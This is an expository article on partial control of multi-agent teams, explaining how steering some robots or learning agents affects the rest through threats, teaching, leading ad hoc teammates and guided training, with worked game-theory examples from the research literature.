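# Steering part of an agent team and predicting how the rest respond

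## What it means to control only part of a team

A group of artificial agents is under partial control when an operator can direct some of its members and the rest act on their own. Suppose twenty mobile robots carry shelves to packing stations in a warehouse, and an operator tells one of them to leave the main aisle and go round by the north wall. The robots queuing behind it find the aisle clear and speed up. Two robots already using the north wall meet it there, not expecting it, and turn back, and one of them blocks a crossing. Within a minute, the order to one robot has led half a dozen to change their routes.

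Real fleets show the same coupling. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes models that forecast robot movements from the records of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, and reports that interactions between robots on a floor produce congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves. The company measures congestion as the share of travel time that a set of robots would have saved if they could pass through one another. A central coordinator assigns the tasks in these warehouses, so Amazon's position differs somewhat from that of the operator above. But the robots still have to get past one another, and changing one robot's journey can change the delay for the rest.

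### Basic terms

In this literature, an agent is a program or machine that receives information about its surroundings and picks actions to pursue a goal. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A steered agent is a team member whose action, goal or instructions an operator sets directly. A command is any change the operator makes to a steered agent. An unsteered agent receives no commands and reacts only to what it observes.

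Engineers write some policies by hand, but agents can also learn them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several agents in a shared environment. Under a team reward, every agent receives the same number, such as one point whenever any robot completes an order. Training is centralised when the learning procedure uses what all the agents observe and do, and independent when each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. A common compromise is to centralise training and then have each agent act on its own observations.

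In all these arrangements, the policies tend to end up adapted to one another. A robot may have learned to yield at a certain crossing because the robots it trained with never did, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. A command to one agent can disrupt this learned coordination even if the operator never knew it existed.

In game theory, an agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If a command moves one agent away from an equilibrium, the other agents' policies may stop being best responses. What happens next depends on whether those agents can notice the change and adjust.

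Finally, ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates that an agent has not trained with and does not control. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) specifies that the agent may influence what its teammates do, but only through the policies they already have. If those policies include an ability to learn, the agent cannot change that ability.

### Controllable and uncontrollable agents

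*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) borrows control theory's distinction between events a designer can bring about and those the designer cannot, and applies it to agents. Controllable agents are those the system's designer directly controls, and all others are uncontrollable. The design problem is to make every agent in the system behave appropriately by designing only the controllable ones.

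Brafman and Tennenholtz also use a warehouse as their example. One designer builds robots to maintain it, and other designers send robots to fetch equipment. To keep order, the first designer sets traffic rules and requires every tool to be returned to its place. This works until a newcomer, under pressure to deliver better performance, builds a robot that ignores the rules and benefits because the others obey them. The first designer cannot reprogram that robot and can only change the robots they control. Brafman and Tennenholtz explore ways of using agents under a designer's control to threaten or teach the rest.

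Controlling part of a team differs from steering a physical process, they argued, because the uncontrollable part has its own aims. They studied two kinds of uncontrollable agent, one that maximises its expected payoff and one that learns by reinforcement. They doubted that the same detailed techniques would work for both, and thought it was too early to say whether a general theory would emerge.

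*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent statement of the problem. A team has M members. At the start of each episode, a random draw outside the learning algorithm's control sets the number of controlled members, N, then picks N agents from a controlled set and M − N from an uncontrolled set. The task is to find policies for the controlled set that earn the highest expected reward over all the teams the draw can produce. The problem reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N = 1 and to ordinary cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning when N = M. Most earlier work addressed one of these two cases. An example between them is a warehouse staffed by robots from companies A and B, where it takes three robots to lift a box.

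Wang and colleagues use a small game to show that controlling several agents but not the whole team needs methods of its own. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if the choices add up to exactly 1. Each uncontrolled agent chooses 1 with probability 1/3. If an algorithm controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whether that agent always chooses 0, always chooses 1 or mixes. Controlling a second agent helps only if the algorithm gives the two agents different roles. If both follow the same policy independently, the team still wins with probability at most 4/9. If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third agent chooses 0, which happens with probability 2/3.

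The newer formulation is narrower than Brafman and Tennenholtz's, in which the uncontrollable agents calculate or learn. Wang and colleagues allow in principle for teammates that adapt, but *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the uncontrolled agents as following fixed, possibly unknown policies and treats their actions as part of the environment's randomness. The value of an action by the controlled agents is then an average over everything the uncontrolled agents may have seen and done, with each history weighted by its probability given what the controlled agents know. This simplifies the mathematics, and when teammates really are fixed, it loses nothing the controlled agents could have used to choose an action. It would be a mistake to apply it to teammates that change their policies in response.

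Control theorists also study partial control of large groups. *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders* (2025) keeps the number of controlled agents fixed and lets the number of uncontrolled agents, which it treats as indistinguishable, tend to infinity.

### What a command changes

The narrowest command fixes a single action, such as stopping now or turning left at this crossing, after which the agent carries on as before. Such a command is an override when it temporarily replaces the agent's own choice. An operator can instead change the agent's goal, say by giving a robot a new destination, and leave the existing policy to find the route. The operator then knows where the robot should end up but not which squares it will cross. For an agent built on a language model, the natural command is a change of prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before it acts. This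 is probably the least exact way to steer, because the model's training determines how it responds to the operator's words. The most drastic command changes the agent itself, by retraining, replacing or removing it.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) formally classifies the ways to intervene in a causal game. A causal game is a diagram of which variables affect which, where some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. The four primitive interventions are fixing a variable, fixing the mechanism behind a variable (for a decision, the rule by which the agent makes it), adding a variable and removing one. The paper proves that any intervention on such a game can be broken down into these. Forcing an agent to turn left fixes a variable, and replacing its policy fixes a mechanism. A new goal or prompt is harder to classify, because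 it can be modelled as either a changed input to the old policy or a new policy.

How the unsteered agents respond depends largely on how long the change lasts. If a robot stops once, its neighbours just drive around it, but if it is given a new policy, its behaviour changes consistently, and neighbours that learn will pick up the new pattern.

### How the rest of the team reacts

An unsteered agent with a fixed policy can still react. If a command parks a robot in its path, a route-finder that avoids occupied squares will go around the robot at once, because the command has changed the route-finder's state but not its policy. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of flocking, where teammates follow a set rule but the agent being designed still directly influences their movements. A learner also responds to the new state, but then updates its policy based on the results, so it may react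 differently next week. A reasoner predicts what the steered agent will do and responds before that happens.

Varying Wang and colleagues' assumption about the uncontrolled agents in the game of zeros and ones shows how much these reactions can differ. If all three agents start by choosing 1 with probability 1/3, the team wins 4/9 of the time. If the operator then commands one of them to always choose 1, the team wins only when both of the others choose 0. If their policies are fixed, this happens with probability 2/3 × 2/3, so the win rate is still 4/9. If they are learners, they find that choosing 1 never wins while choosing 0 often does, so both drift towards 0 and the win rate rises towards 1. If they are reasoners that know of the command, they can switch to 0 immediately and win every time. Reasoners that do not know of it have no reason to change, so the win rate stays at 4/9.

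How a reasoning agent responds depends on what it knows, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds this into its definitions. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents learn of the change before they settle on their policies and may adapt. In a post-policy intervention, the change comes after they have settled on their policies, which they keep. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that they do so even when those policies are no longer rational.

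The running example is a worker and a firm. The worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and the firm sees only whether the worker went to university. A job is worth 5 to the worker, while going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. If the worker is forced to go to university and the firm knows this, the firm learns nothing from the degree. Hiring is still its better choice, with an average gain of 0.5 against an average loss of 0.5 for refusing, so the worker gets 3.5 on average.

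If the firm does not know that the worker was forced to go to university, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the two had reached. In one that Hammond and colleagues list, no worker goes to university and the firm hires everyone without a degree. Since the firm never meets a graduate, its rule for graduates does not affect its payoff and could range from always hiring them to never hiring them. The forced worker's average payoff can therefore be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Anyone who steers part of a trained team faces the same difficulty. Training directly shapes the unsteered agents' behaviour only in the situations that arise during it, and a command may well create a new one.

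Mishra and colleagues extend the scheme to cases where the unsteered agents are not equally well informed, because each sees its own subset of the interventions. This is more likely in a warehouse, where robots from the operator's own company may receive notice of a diversion that a visiting company's robots don't.

### Neighbouring problems

Directing every agent is a different task from directing only some of them. A central controller for three robots with six possible moves each may find it hard to compute which of the 216 joint moves to choose, but no robot then responds with a choice of its own. *Mean-field optimal control with stochastic leaders* also distinguishes its problem from differential games, where every agent is controlled but the controllers may have competing objectives.

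Controlling part of a team is different from changing the team's environment. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish acting in an environment, such as picking up a box, from changing its properties, such as how much the agents can observe. By this distinction, an operator who closes an aisle by parking a steered robot across it is exercising partial control, but one who closes the same aisle by redrawing the floor plan is changing the environment.

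An operator can also change the rewards, and here too the agents may respond in unwelcome ways. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Suppose the authorities decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Cooperating now seems reasonable to her, and she does it half the time. Bob, who doesn't know about the change, still defects, so their expected combined sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5. The authorities changed the payoffs and let both prisoners respond, without steering either. The boundary between steering agents and changing rewards is not perfectly sharp, since a steered agent that threatens punishment also changes what others can expect to earn, but it does so through its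 own actions within the existing rules.

### Three questions

A command to some agents in a team can also change the behaviour of agents left to their own policies. The questions are which unsteered agents change their behaviour, how the command's effect reaches them, and how much of the final result is due to them. In the warehouse, the diverted robot's longer trip accounts for only part of the change in the day's deliveries.

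A command can change what agents do without changing the team's result. When the operator commands one agent to choose 1 and the others are fixed, the win rate remains 4/9, so someone who watched only the wins would miss the command's effect, which is called masking. The result can also stay the same through compensation, where the other agents offset the command, as when robots pick up the orders that a slowed teammate leaves behind. An observer who sees only the total cannot distinguish compensation from a command that had no effect.

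Partial control also raises the question of who is responsible for the outcome. Suppose company A diverts its robot, company B's robot swerves to avoid it, and the swerve injures someone. Company A's command would have been harmless on an empty floor, and company B gave no command, though its engineers built or trained the policy that made its robot swerve.

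## Influencing agents that reason or learn: threats, teaching and leading

An operator who cannot command an agent can still change what the agent gets for its actions. If a steered robot blocks a visiting robot every time it cuts through a closed aisle, the visitor may give up the shortcut because it either foresaw the blocking or learned from it. Threats suit an agent that works out its payoffs in advance, and teaching suits one that learns from the payoffs it receives. A simpler agent responds only to its teammate's last action, and a steered teammate can lead it.

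### Threats

Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed threats as a way to deal with the newcomer in their warehouse who ignores the traffic rules. In their model, chance repeatedly picks two agents from a population to play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs (the row agent's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

The designer's rule is that everyone cooperates, which gives the highest total. An agent that breaks the rule while the others keep it earns 10 instead of 2. To prevent this, the designer programs some of the controlled agents to watch for defectors and to defect permanently once they spot one.

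Suppose a known defector meets a punishing agent with probability q and a conforming agent otherwise. A punisher limits its payoff to −5 and a conformer gives it 10, so it expects 10(1 − q) − 5q = 10 − 15q per meeting. Obeying the rule yields 2, so defection is worse than obeying once q exceeds 8/15, or about 53%. If the defector is equally likely to meet any of 15 other robots, eight punishers make it indifferent between defecting and obeying, and nine make obeying the better choice.

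That is a lot of punishers, and they are harder to program than ordinary conformers because they have to detect defection and switch strategy. A harsher punishment would reduce the number needed. A newcomer that defects gains 8 against a conformer and loses 7 against a punisher, and the threshold share of punishers is the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. If punishers could impose a loss of 24 instead of 7, they would need to be only about a quarter of the population. To find the harshest punishment a game allows, Brafman and Tennenholtz replace the punisher's payoff with the negative of the defector's and solve the resulting zero-sum game. They prove that the punisher's equilibrium strategy in that game holds the defector to the lowest payoff anyone can enforce. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that strategy is to defect, which holds the defector to −5.

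The share of punishers needed also depends on the rule. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 0 instead of 2, mutual cooperation ties with either agent defecting alone for the highest total payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition then requires more than two-thirds of the population to be punishers if the rule is that both agents cooperate, but only a little over one-third if the rule is that one agent in each pair cooperates and the other defects, because the agent told to defect would gain nothing by disobeying. The roles are random, so each agent averages 0 under either rule.

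The threat works only if the newcomer's designer knows about it and believes it. Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed hardwiring the punishment and making it common knowledge. If the threat succeeds, nobody defects and the punishers never have to act. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assumed that defectors act alone, but robots from one company could cooperate with one another and defect only against strangers, which would offset some of the punishment.

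The figure of 8/15 applies only to an agent that maximises its expected payoff, and Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that agents may decide in other ways. A single punisher deters an agent that guards against its worst outcome if that agent trusts the others to obey, because defecting could yield −5 and obeying always yields 2. If it fears that others may also defect, obeying could yield −10, so it defects however many punishers there are.

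A learner that does not know about the threat is harder to influence. Once it has defected, the punishers defect against it whatever it does, so cooperating brings it an average of 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q, while defecting brings 10 − 15q. Defecting is better by 8 − 3q, which is at least 5, so the learner keeps defecting even if everyone it meets is a punisher. To change its behaviour, the steered agents would have to respond to its cooperation as well as its defection.

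### Teaching

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's second study, a steered teacher and an unsteered student play the same game repeatedly. The teacher knows the payoffs, but the student has to learn them by trial and error.

Teaching is easy when one of the teacher's actions makes the desired action the student's better choice, because the teacher can just keep playing its own action. It is impossible when, for example, the desired action gives the student a payoff of 3 or −2, depending on the teacher's action, and the alternative gives 5 or 6. The student will then learn the alternative whatever the teacher does. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases. Defecting gives the student a higher payoff against either of the teacher's actions, so no constant policy works. But the student does better when both cooperate than when both defect, and a teacher can exploit this by varying its own actions.

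Brafman and Tennenholtz's experiments used a prisoner's dilemma that pays 10 each for mutual cooperation and −6 each for mutual defection. An agent that defects alone gets 13 and its partner gets −13. Their simplest student, a blind learner, cannot see what the teacher does and keeps one estimate of what each action is worth. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. It tends to pick the action with the higher estimate, and a temperature setting, T, determines how random its choices are. It cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^((D − C)/T)), where C and D are its estimates for cooperating and defecting.

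The two estimates contain everything about the student's past that bears on its future behaviour. This makes teaching a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker observes a state, picks an action and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. The decision-maker is the teacher and the state is the pair (C, D). If the teacher cooperates, either the student cooperates and C moves towards 10, or it defects and D moves towards 13. If the teacher defects, either C moves towards −13 or D moves towards −6. The teacher's reward in a state is the probability that the student cooperates there. The best achievable value of a state s is then

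V(s) = U(s) + γ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where U(s) is the chance of cooperation, a is the teacher's action, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives earlier success slightly more weight. Standard methods compute V by repeated approximation, and the optimal teaching policy takes the maximising action in each state. Its value is also an upper limit on how far any agent could influence this student. To use the policy, the teacher must know the student's estimates, which it can work out if it knows where they started and how they change.

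A single step shows why the teacher needs to plan. If both estimates start at 0 and T is 1, the student cooperates half the time. If the teacher cooperates, C rises to 1 or D rises to 1.3, and the student's chance of cooperating next time averages 47%. If the teacher defects, C falls to −1.3 or D falls to −0.6, and the chance averages 43%. Either move makes cooperation a little less likely. The teacher makes progress only when it can guess what the student is about to do and make the same move.

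Brafman and Tennenholtz approximated the optimal policy over about 40,000 states, which took 12 hours on a workstation of the time. At temperatures of 1 or below, the student cooperated almost always. The results changed abruptly at about 2.5, and at higher temperatures the student was too random for the teacher to anticipate. When another blind learner replaced the teacher, cooperation approached 80% at low temperatures, but the two never settled on mutual cooperation.

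They also tried tit-for-tat, which needs no model of the student because the teacher just copies the student's previous move, but it did poorly. A blind learner attributes each payoff to the action it has just taken, so if it defects and then cooperates, it attributes the low payoff from the teacher's delayed defection to cooperating. A more lenient version, which defected only after two defections in a row, did somewhat better but was still disappointing.

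Tit-for-tat suits a student that can connect its move with the teacher's reply. Brafman and Tennenholtz's other student remembers the last pair of moves and takes future payoffs into account. They could not compute an optimal policy for teaching it, because even this short memory gives the problem about 10¹⁸ states. But tit-for-tat got the student to cooperate almost 100% of the time at temperatures above 3. At very low temperatures, a learner identical to the student was a better teacher than tit-for-tat, probably because the student experimented too little to discover that cooperating would lead the tit-for-tat teacher to cooperate.

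It is possible to guess in advance whether tit-for-tat will work. Suppose the student is as likely to cooperate as to defect, and compare what each choice earns it in this round and the next. Let a be its payoff for mutual cooperation, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for mutual defection, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next round. Cooperation comes out ahead if

a + b + δ(a + c) − [c + d + δ(b + d)] > 0.

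With the experimental payoffs, the left side is −10 + 42δ. It equals 27.8 for the student with a memory, which had a δ of 0.9, and −10 for a blind learner, which gives the next round no weight. Brafman and Tennenholtz tested this measure on a range of payoffs and values of δ. When it was negative, almost all cooperation rates were below 20%, and when it exceeded 8, most were above 65%. Values between 0 and 8 were a poor predictor of the cooperation rate.

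A teacher can also exploit a student's tendency to stop trying alternatives. In another experiment, two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds. If both push hard, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 2 and its partner 6, and if neither does, each earns 1. A teacher that always pushes gently will teach the student to push hard, but then only the student pushes hard. Brafman and Tennenholtz had the teacher push gently for a set number of rounds and then push hard for the rest. With a well-chosen switching point, the student went on pushing hard most of the time, and the pair did far better than two learners without a teacher, which made only 7,618 hard pushes. After the switch, the student would have earned 6 instead of 3 by pushing gently, but a student that has settled on pushing hard rarely tries it. A reasoning agent that foresaw the switch would have pushed gently and waited for it.

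### Leading a teammate with the same goal

A teammate may want the same result as the leader and still need guidance. In *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) imagine an old Mars rover joined by a new one that knows more about the planet. The rovers cannot communicate and nobody can reprogram the old one, but the old rover observes the new one and adapts. If they take turns, the new rover may spend a day in a second-best area to show the old one what that area yields.

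If the rovers act at the same time, the new one can lead through its choice of actions. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, had already worked out the basic case. Each agent has three actions, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Teammate plays 0 | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
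| **Leader plays 1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Leader plays 2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The teammate assumes the leader will repeat its last action and plays the best response. In this matrix, that means copying the leader's last number. The pair has settled at 25, and the leader's goal is to reach 40.

If the leader jumps straight to action 2, the teammate is still playing 0, so the team earns 0 in that round and 40 from then on. That is a loss of 40 compared with earning 40 throughout. If the leader plays 1 first, the team earns 10 in that round, 33 in the next as the leader moves to 2 and the teammate to 1, and 40 after that. This route loses 30 + 7 = 37, which is 3 less than the jump, though it takes a round longer to reach 40. Stone and colleagues also count the 15 lost in the starting round, which brings the losses to 55 for the jump and 52 for the slower route. On either route, the team has earned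 more in total by the third round than it would have by staying at 25.

When a teammate remembers only one move, an algorithm can quickly find the route that gives up the least payoff, even in large matrices. In 44 of 1,000 random three-by-three matrices, Stone and colleagues found that the leader does better, from at least one starting point, by taking an indirect route to the best row than by jumping straight to it.

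The better route can change when the teammate has a longer memory. Suppose the teammate responds to the mix of the leader's last three actions. If the leader jumps, it has to play 2 twice before the teammate follows, for a total loss of 80. If it goes through the middle row, it has to play 1 twice and then 2 three times before the teammate reaches the last column, for a total loss of 60 + 21 = 81. Jumping is now slightly better. Stone and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although they print a wider gap because they enter the starting loss on the middle-row route as 25 instead of 15. They also prove that finding the best route is NP-hard when the teammate has a longer memory, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

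A teammate's random actions can change which joint action the leader should aim for, as well as the sequence of actions that leads there. If the teammate sometimes acts at random, the leader has to consider every payoff in its row, since any of them may come up. In one four-by-four matrix, the leader should aim for a payoff of 100 when the teammate acts at random 30% of the time, but at 40% it should aim for a 99 in a row whose other payoffs are better.

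### Leading several teammates

With one best-response teammate, the leader can always reach the best payoff eventually. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that this fails with two, because they also respond to each other. In their example, each of three agents chooses 0 or 1. If the leader plays 1, the team's payoffs are:

| | Third agent plays 0 | Third agent plays 1 |
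|---|---|---|
| **Second agent plays 0** | 8 | 6 |
| **Second agent plays 1** | 4 | 20 |

Both teammates start at 0. If either switched alone, the payoff would fall from 8 to 6 or 4, so neither does. They also have no reason to switch when the leader plays 0, and 8 is the most the leader can get. In a second example with different payoffs, the third agent switches first, the second follows, and the team reaches 20 after one intermediate round at 14.

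When the best payoff is out of reach, the leader should aim for the best repeating cycle of joint actions it can reach. Agmon and Stone find these cycles by drawing a graph in which each point is a joint action and each arrow is a possible next step. A longer memory opens a route to the best payoff in one of their examples and closes one in another. Extra leaders do not guarantee success. If every combination of the leaders' actions leaves two followers with payoffs like those in the table, the followers will stay at 0 no matter how many leaders there are.

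### When the leader misjudges its teammate

All these calculations assume that the leader knows how its teammate chooses. Suppose that in the three-by-three matrix the teammate always plays 0. The leader's best policy would be to stay at 25. If it jumps to 2 instead, it earns 0 in the first round, as it expected, and 0 again when the teammate fails to follow, which is 50 less than it would have earned by staying. If it takes the middle route, it has earned 40 less than by staying when it discovers the mistake. The leader can also wrongly conclude that its teammate is fixed, because a teammate with a three-move memory behaves in exactly the same way for the first two rounds of a jump, and a leader that gave up after two zeros would stop one round before earning 40.

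A wrong guess about a teammate's type can do lasting damage in a larger team. *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) describes a team of four in which two members are best-responders and a third may be either a best-responder or another leader. If the steered agent mistakes the other leader for a best-responder, the two leaders' actions conflict and the team gets stuck in a cycle where its reward alternates between 1 and 6, averaging 3.5 when it could have had 20. Discovering the mistake does not help, because the best-responders no longer have a reason to leave the cycle.

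Agmon and colleagues therefore have the leader weigh its options at such points of no return. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the teammate of unknown type is another leader, the action suited to a leader has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7, compared with 6.8 for the other action. They also counted how often wrong guesses mattered in 10 million random games for four agents with three actions each. When the leader assumed that its teammate was a best-responder, but the teammate would never take one of its actions, the team missed the best reachable cycle in 58,990 games. Weighing all the possible types reduced this to 16,829. Such failures were rare, but Agmon and colleagues warn that random games may not resemble the ones agents actually face.

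A leader can find out by experiment what its partner can do. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) compare the problem to two strangers who each speak several languages and have to settle on one. They first train agents that each stick to one convention, meaning a way of playing that works only with partners who play the same way. They then train followers that can adapt to some conventions but not others. The final agent trains with both groups, so it learns to test which conventions a partner can follow, to lead towards the best of them, and to follow if the partner won't change. In two simple coordination games, it did better than earlier methods, particularly where some conventions gave higher rewards than others. It treats the partner's policy as fixed and looks for the best behaviour that policy already contains, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's teacher tries to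 change how the partner learns.

Training partners also affect whether an agent takes the lead. In *NestRL* (2026), an agent learned to commit first after training with partners that tended to wait for others to reveal their plans. With unfamiliar partners of this kind, it committed first in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23.3% to 46.0% for agents trained by other methods, whose hesitation led to deadlocks. When it did not know what its partner could do, it picked up a single ingredient and held it to see how the partner would respond. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) rewards leading more directly. A model estimates which known patterns of teamwork the current game resembles, and the agent earns a bonus when its team moves towards patterns that have scored well.

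Each of these methods needs a partner whose behaviour depends on what the leader does, and a partner with a learned policy may not respond in this way. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested models meant to adapt to new teammates during play, using the history of play so far. Even when given their teammates' exact actions, the models did not genuinely adapt. Clear signals from a leader would therefore probably do little to change how such a model plays.

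## Training a whole team through one guided agent

An operator who is present while a team trains can give one agent an extra goal and let the others learn to respond to that agent. A leader that joins a finished team, by contrast, has to work with the policies its teammates already have. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the first approach targeted intervention. Their example is cars merging onto a highway. Instructing every car at once is impractical, but if one car is told to yield or adjust its speed, the cars around it may be able to coordinate with it.

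The method is meant for tasks with several equally good solutions. Suppose three agents have to cover three landmarks. There are six ways to assign the agents to the landmarks, and each is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that leaves its landmark for another agent's leaves one uncovered. The hard part is getting all the agents to learn the same assignment. If the operator rewards one agent for always going to landmark 1, only two of the six assignments remain. The other two agents still have to divide landmarks 2 and 3, but there are fewer ways for them to fail to coordinate.

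### Influence diagrams and relevance graphs

Liu and colleagues use multi-agent influence diagrams to work out when guidance should help. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams in 2003, and the causal games described earlier are also based on them. A diagram has a node for every decision, chance event and payoff. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and arrows into a payoff show what determines it.

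A relevance graph is derived from the diagram and contains only the decisions. An arrow runs from decision X to decision Y if the agent making Y needs to know the rule behind X to choose well. We can test for an arrow by imagining a hidden switch that changes the rule at X, while holding constant what the agent at Y observes and does. The arrow belongs in the graph if flipping the switch can still change a payoff that this agent cares about.

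Liu and colleagues give an example with two logistics companies that share a warehouse. Each programs its robots either to save space or to move items quickly, and the payoffs are as follows (company A's first):

| | B saves space | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A saves space** | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| **A goes for speed** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each company does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one worth 9 to each company and one worth 5. Because each company's best choice depends on the other's, the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to A, which form a cycle.

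An algorithm can solve the decisions in order, starting with those that influence the others, unless they form a cycle, which leaves no decision to start from. If the companies learn separately, each is adapting to a policy that is also changing, and they may end up with choices that don't match. Centralised training avoids this by solving all the decisions in the cycle together, as one large decision.

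Taking turns does not necessarily remove a cycle. In the hiring game from earlier, the worker decides about university before the firm decides whether to hire, yet Mishra and colleagues find that each one's rule is relevant to the other's. The firm cannot see whether a worker is lazy, so the value of a degree as evidence depends on which workers get one. If the firm could see laziness directly, it would hire the hard workers and reject the lazy ones whatever the workers' rule was, and the arrow from worker to firm would disappear.

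Guidance is supposed to break the cycle by settling one agent's decision from outside. If company A reliably saves space, B can work out that its best response is to save space too. The guidance doesn't have to be fully reliable. If A saves space with probability p, B expects 3 + 6p from saving space and 5 + p from speed, so it prefers saving space once p exceeds 40%.

The guidance also has to be strong enough. Suppose the operator gives A a bonus for saving space. If B goes for speed, A gets 3 plus the bonus by saving space and 5 by going for speed. With a bonus of 1, A's best choice still depends on B's, and both equilibria remain. Only a bonus above 2 makes saving space A's better choice whatever B does. Liu and colleagues treat the guided graph as free of cycles, but in their experiments the guided agent keeps the team's task reward and receives the added reward as well. Its best action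 can still depend on its teammates' actions, unless the added reward is large enough to outweigh their effect on its task reward.

### The pre-strategy intervention

Liu and colleagues call the command a pre-strategy intervention. They add a new decision, the pre-decision, as an input to the chosen agent's decision. A rule called the pre-policy takes the agent's observations and a signal representing the added goal, and produces the pre-strategy that the agent receives before it acts. The agent still chooses its own action. The name adapts the pre-policy intervention of Hammond and colleagues, who used the idea to reason about games, whereas Liu and colleagues use it to train agents.

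The total payoff U is the task payoff plus the payoff for the added goal. Liu and colleagues assume that the preferred equilibrium is one of several that all achieve the highest possible task payoff, so reaching the added goal costs the task nothing. (Their own warehouse example breaks this assumption, since one of its equilibria is plainly better than the other.) The causal effect of the guidance is the change it makes to the probability that U reaches a desired value u*:

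effect = Σ P(U = u* | σ) · P(σ | guidance) − Σ P(U = u* | σ) · P(σ)

Here σ runs over the equilibria, P(σ) is the probability that an unguided team ends up at σ, and P(σ | guidance) is the same probability for a guided team. Suppose unguided companies settle on space half the time and on speed half the time, while guided companies always settle on space. If u* is the payoff when both save space, the effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

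The second sum doesn't depend on the guidance, so maximising the effect means maximising the first sum. In practice, the training computes neither sum. The pre-policy, a small neural network inside the guided agent, learns together with the rest of the team by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward plus the added reward. The experiments come closest to measuring the effect when they compare guided teams with unguided ones.

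Liu and colleagues prove that some pre-strategy does not lower the probability of the desired outcome, and that some pre-strategy achieves the largest possible effect. The first claim holds because the operator can always do nothing. The second follows from a standard theorem about maxima, provided that the range of possible pre-strategies is closed and bounded and that the probability of success takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The largest possible effect may be zero. For example, guiding the leader would not help in Agmon and Stone's game where two followers stay at 0 whatever the leader does. The result also does not establish that training will find the best pre-strategy, or which agent to guide.

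The condition about jumps matters because best responses can change abruptly. In rock, paper, scissors, if one player starts playing rock slightly less often than the other two moves, the opponent's best response no longer includes paper. Liu and colleagues offer this example to support their assumption, but it shows only that jumps occur, not that they are the kind the theorem allows.

### Experiments in navigation and Hanabi

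In the navigation task, three agents move on a flat surface with three landmarks and must avoid collisions. In one version, the guided agent gets a higher reward the closer it is to one predetermined landmark. In the other, its target is the landmark farthest from its teammates, measured by the distance from each landmark to whichever teammate is nearer to it.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They spend shared tokens to give hints, recover tokens by discarding, and try to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. Good teams rely on conventions about what a hint or a discard implies, and different conventions can be equilibria. Most of the experiments used two players and guided one of them towards one of two conventions. Under "5 Save", if the teammate holds a 5 that no one has hinted at, the guided player loses a point of added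 reward for giving a hint about anything else. Each colour has only one 5, so discarding it by mistake makes the colour impossible to finish. Under "The Chop", the guided player loses points for discarding any card other than the one the convention marks, so its teammate can learn to predict its discards.

Liu and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and plotted the mean returns with 95% confidence intervals, but did not tabulate the final scores. They measured returns on the task and on the added goal separately. A run typically lasted 2 million steps (about five minutes) in navigation and a billion steps (about an hour) in Hanabi.

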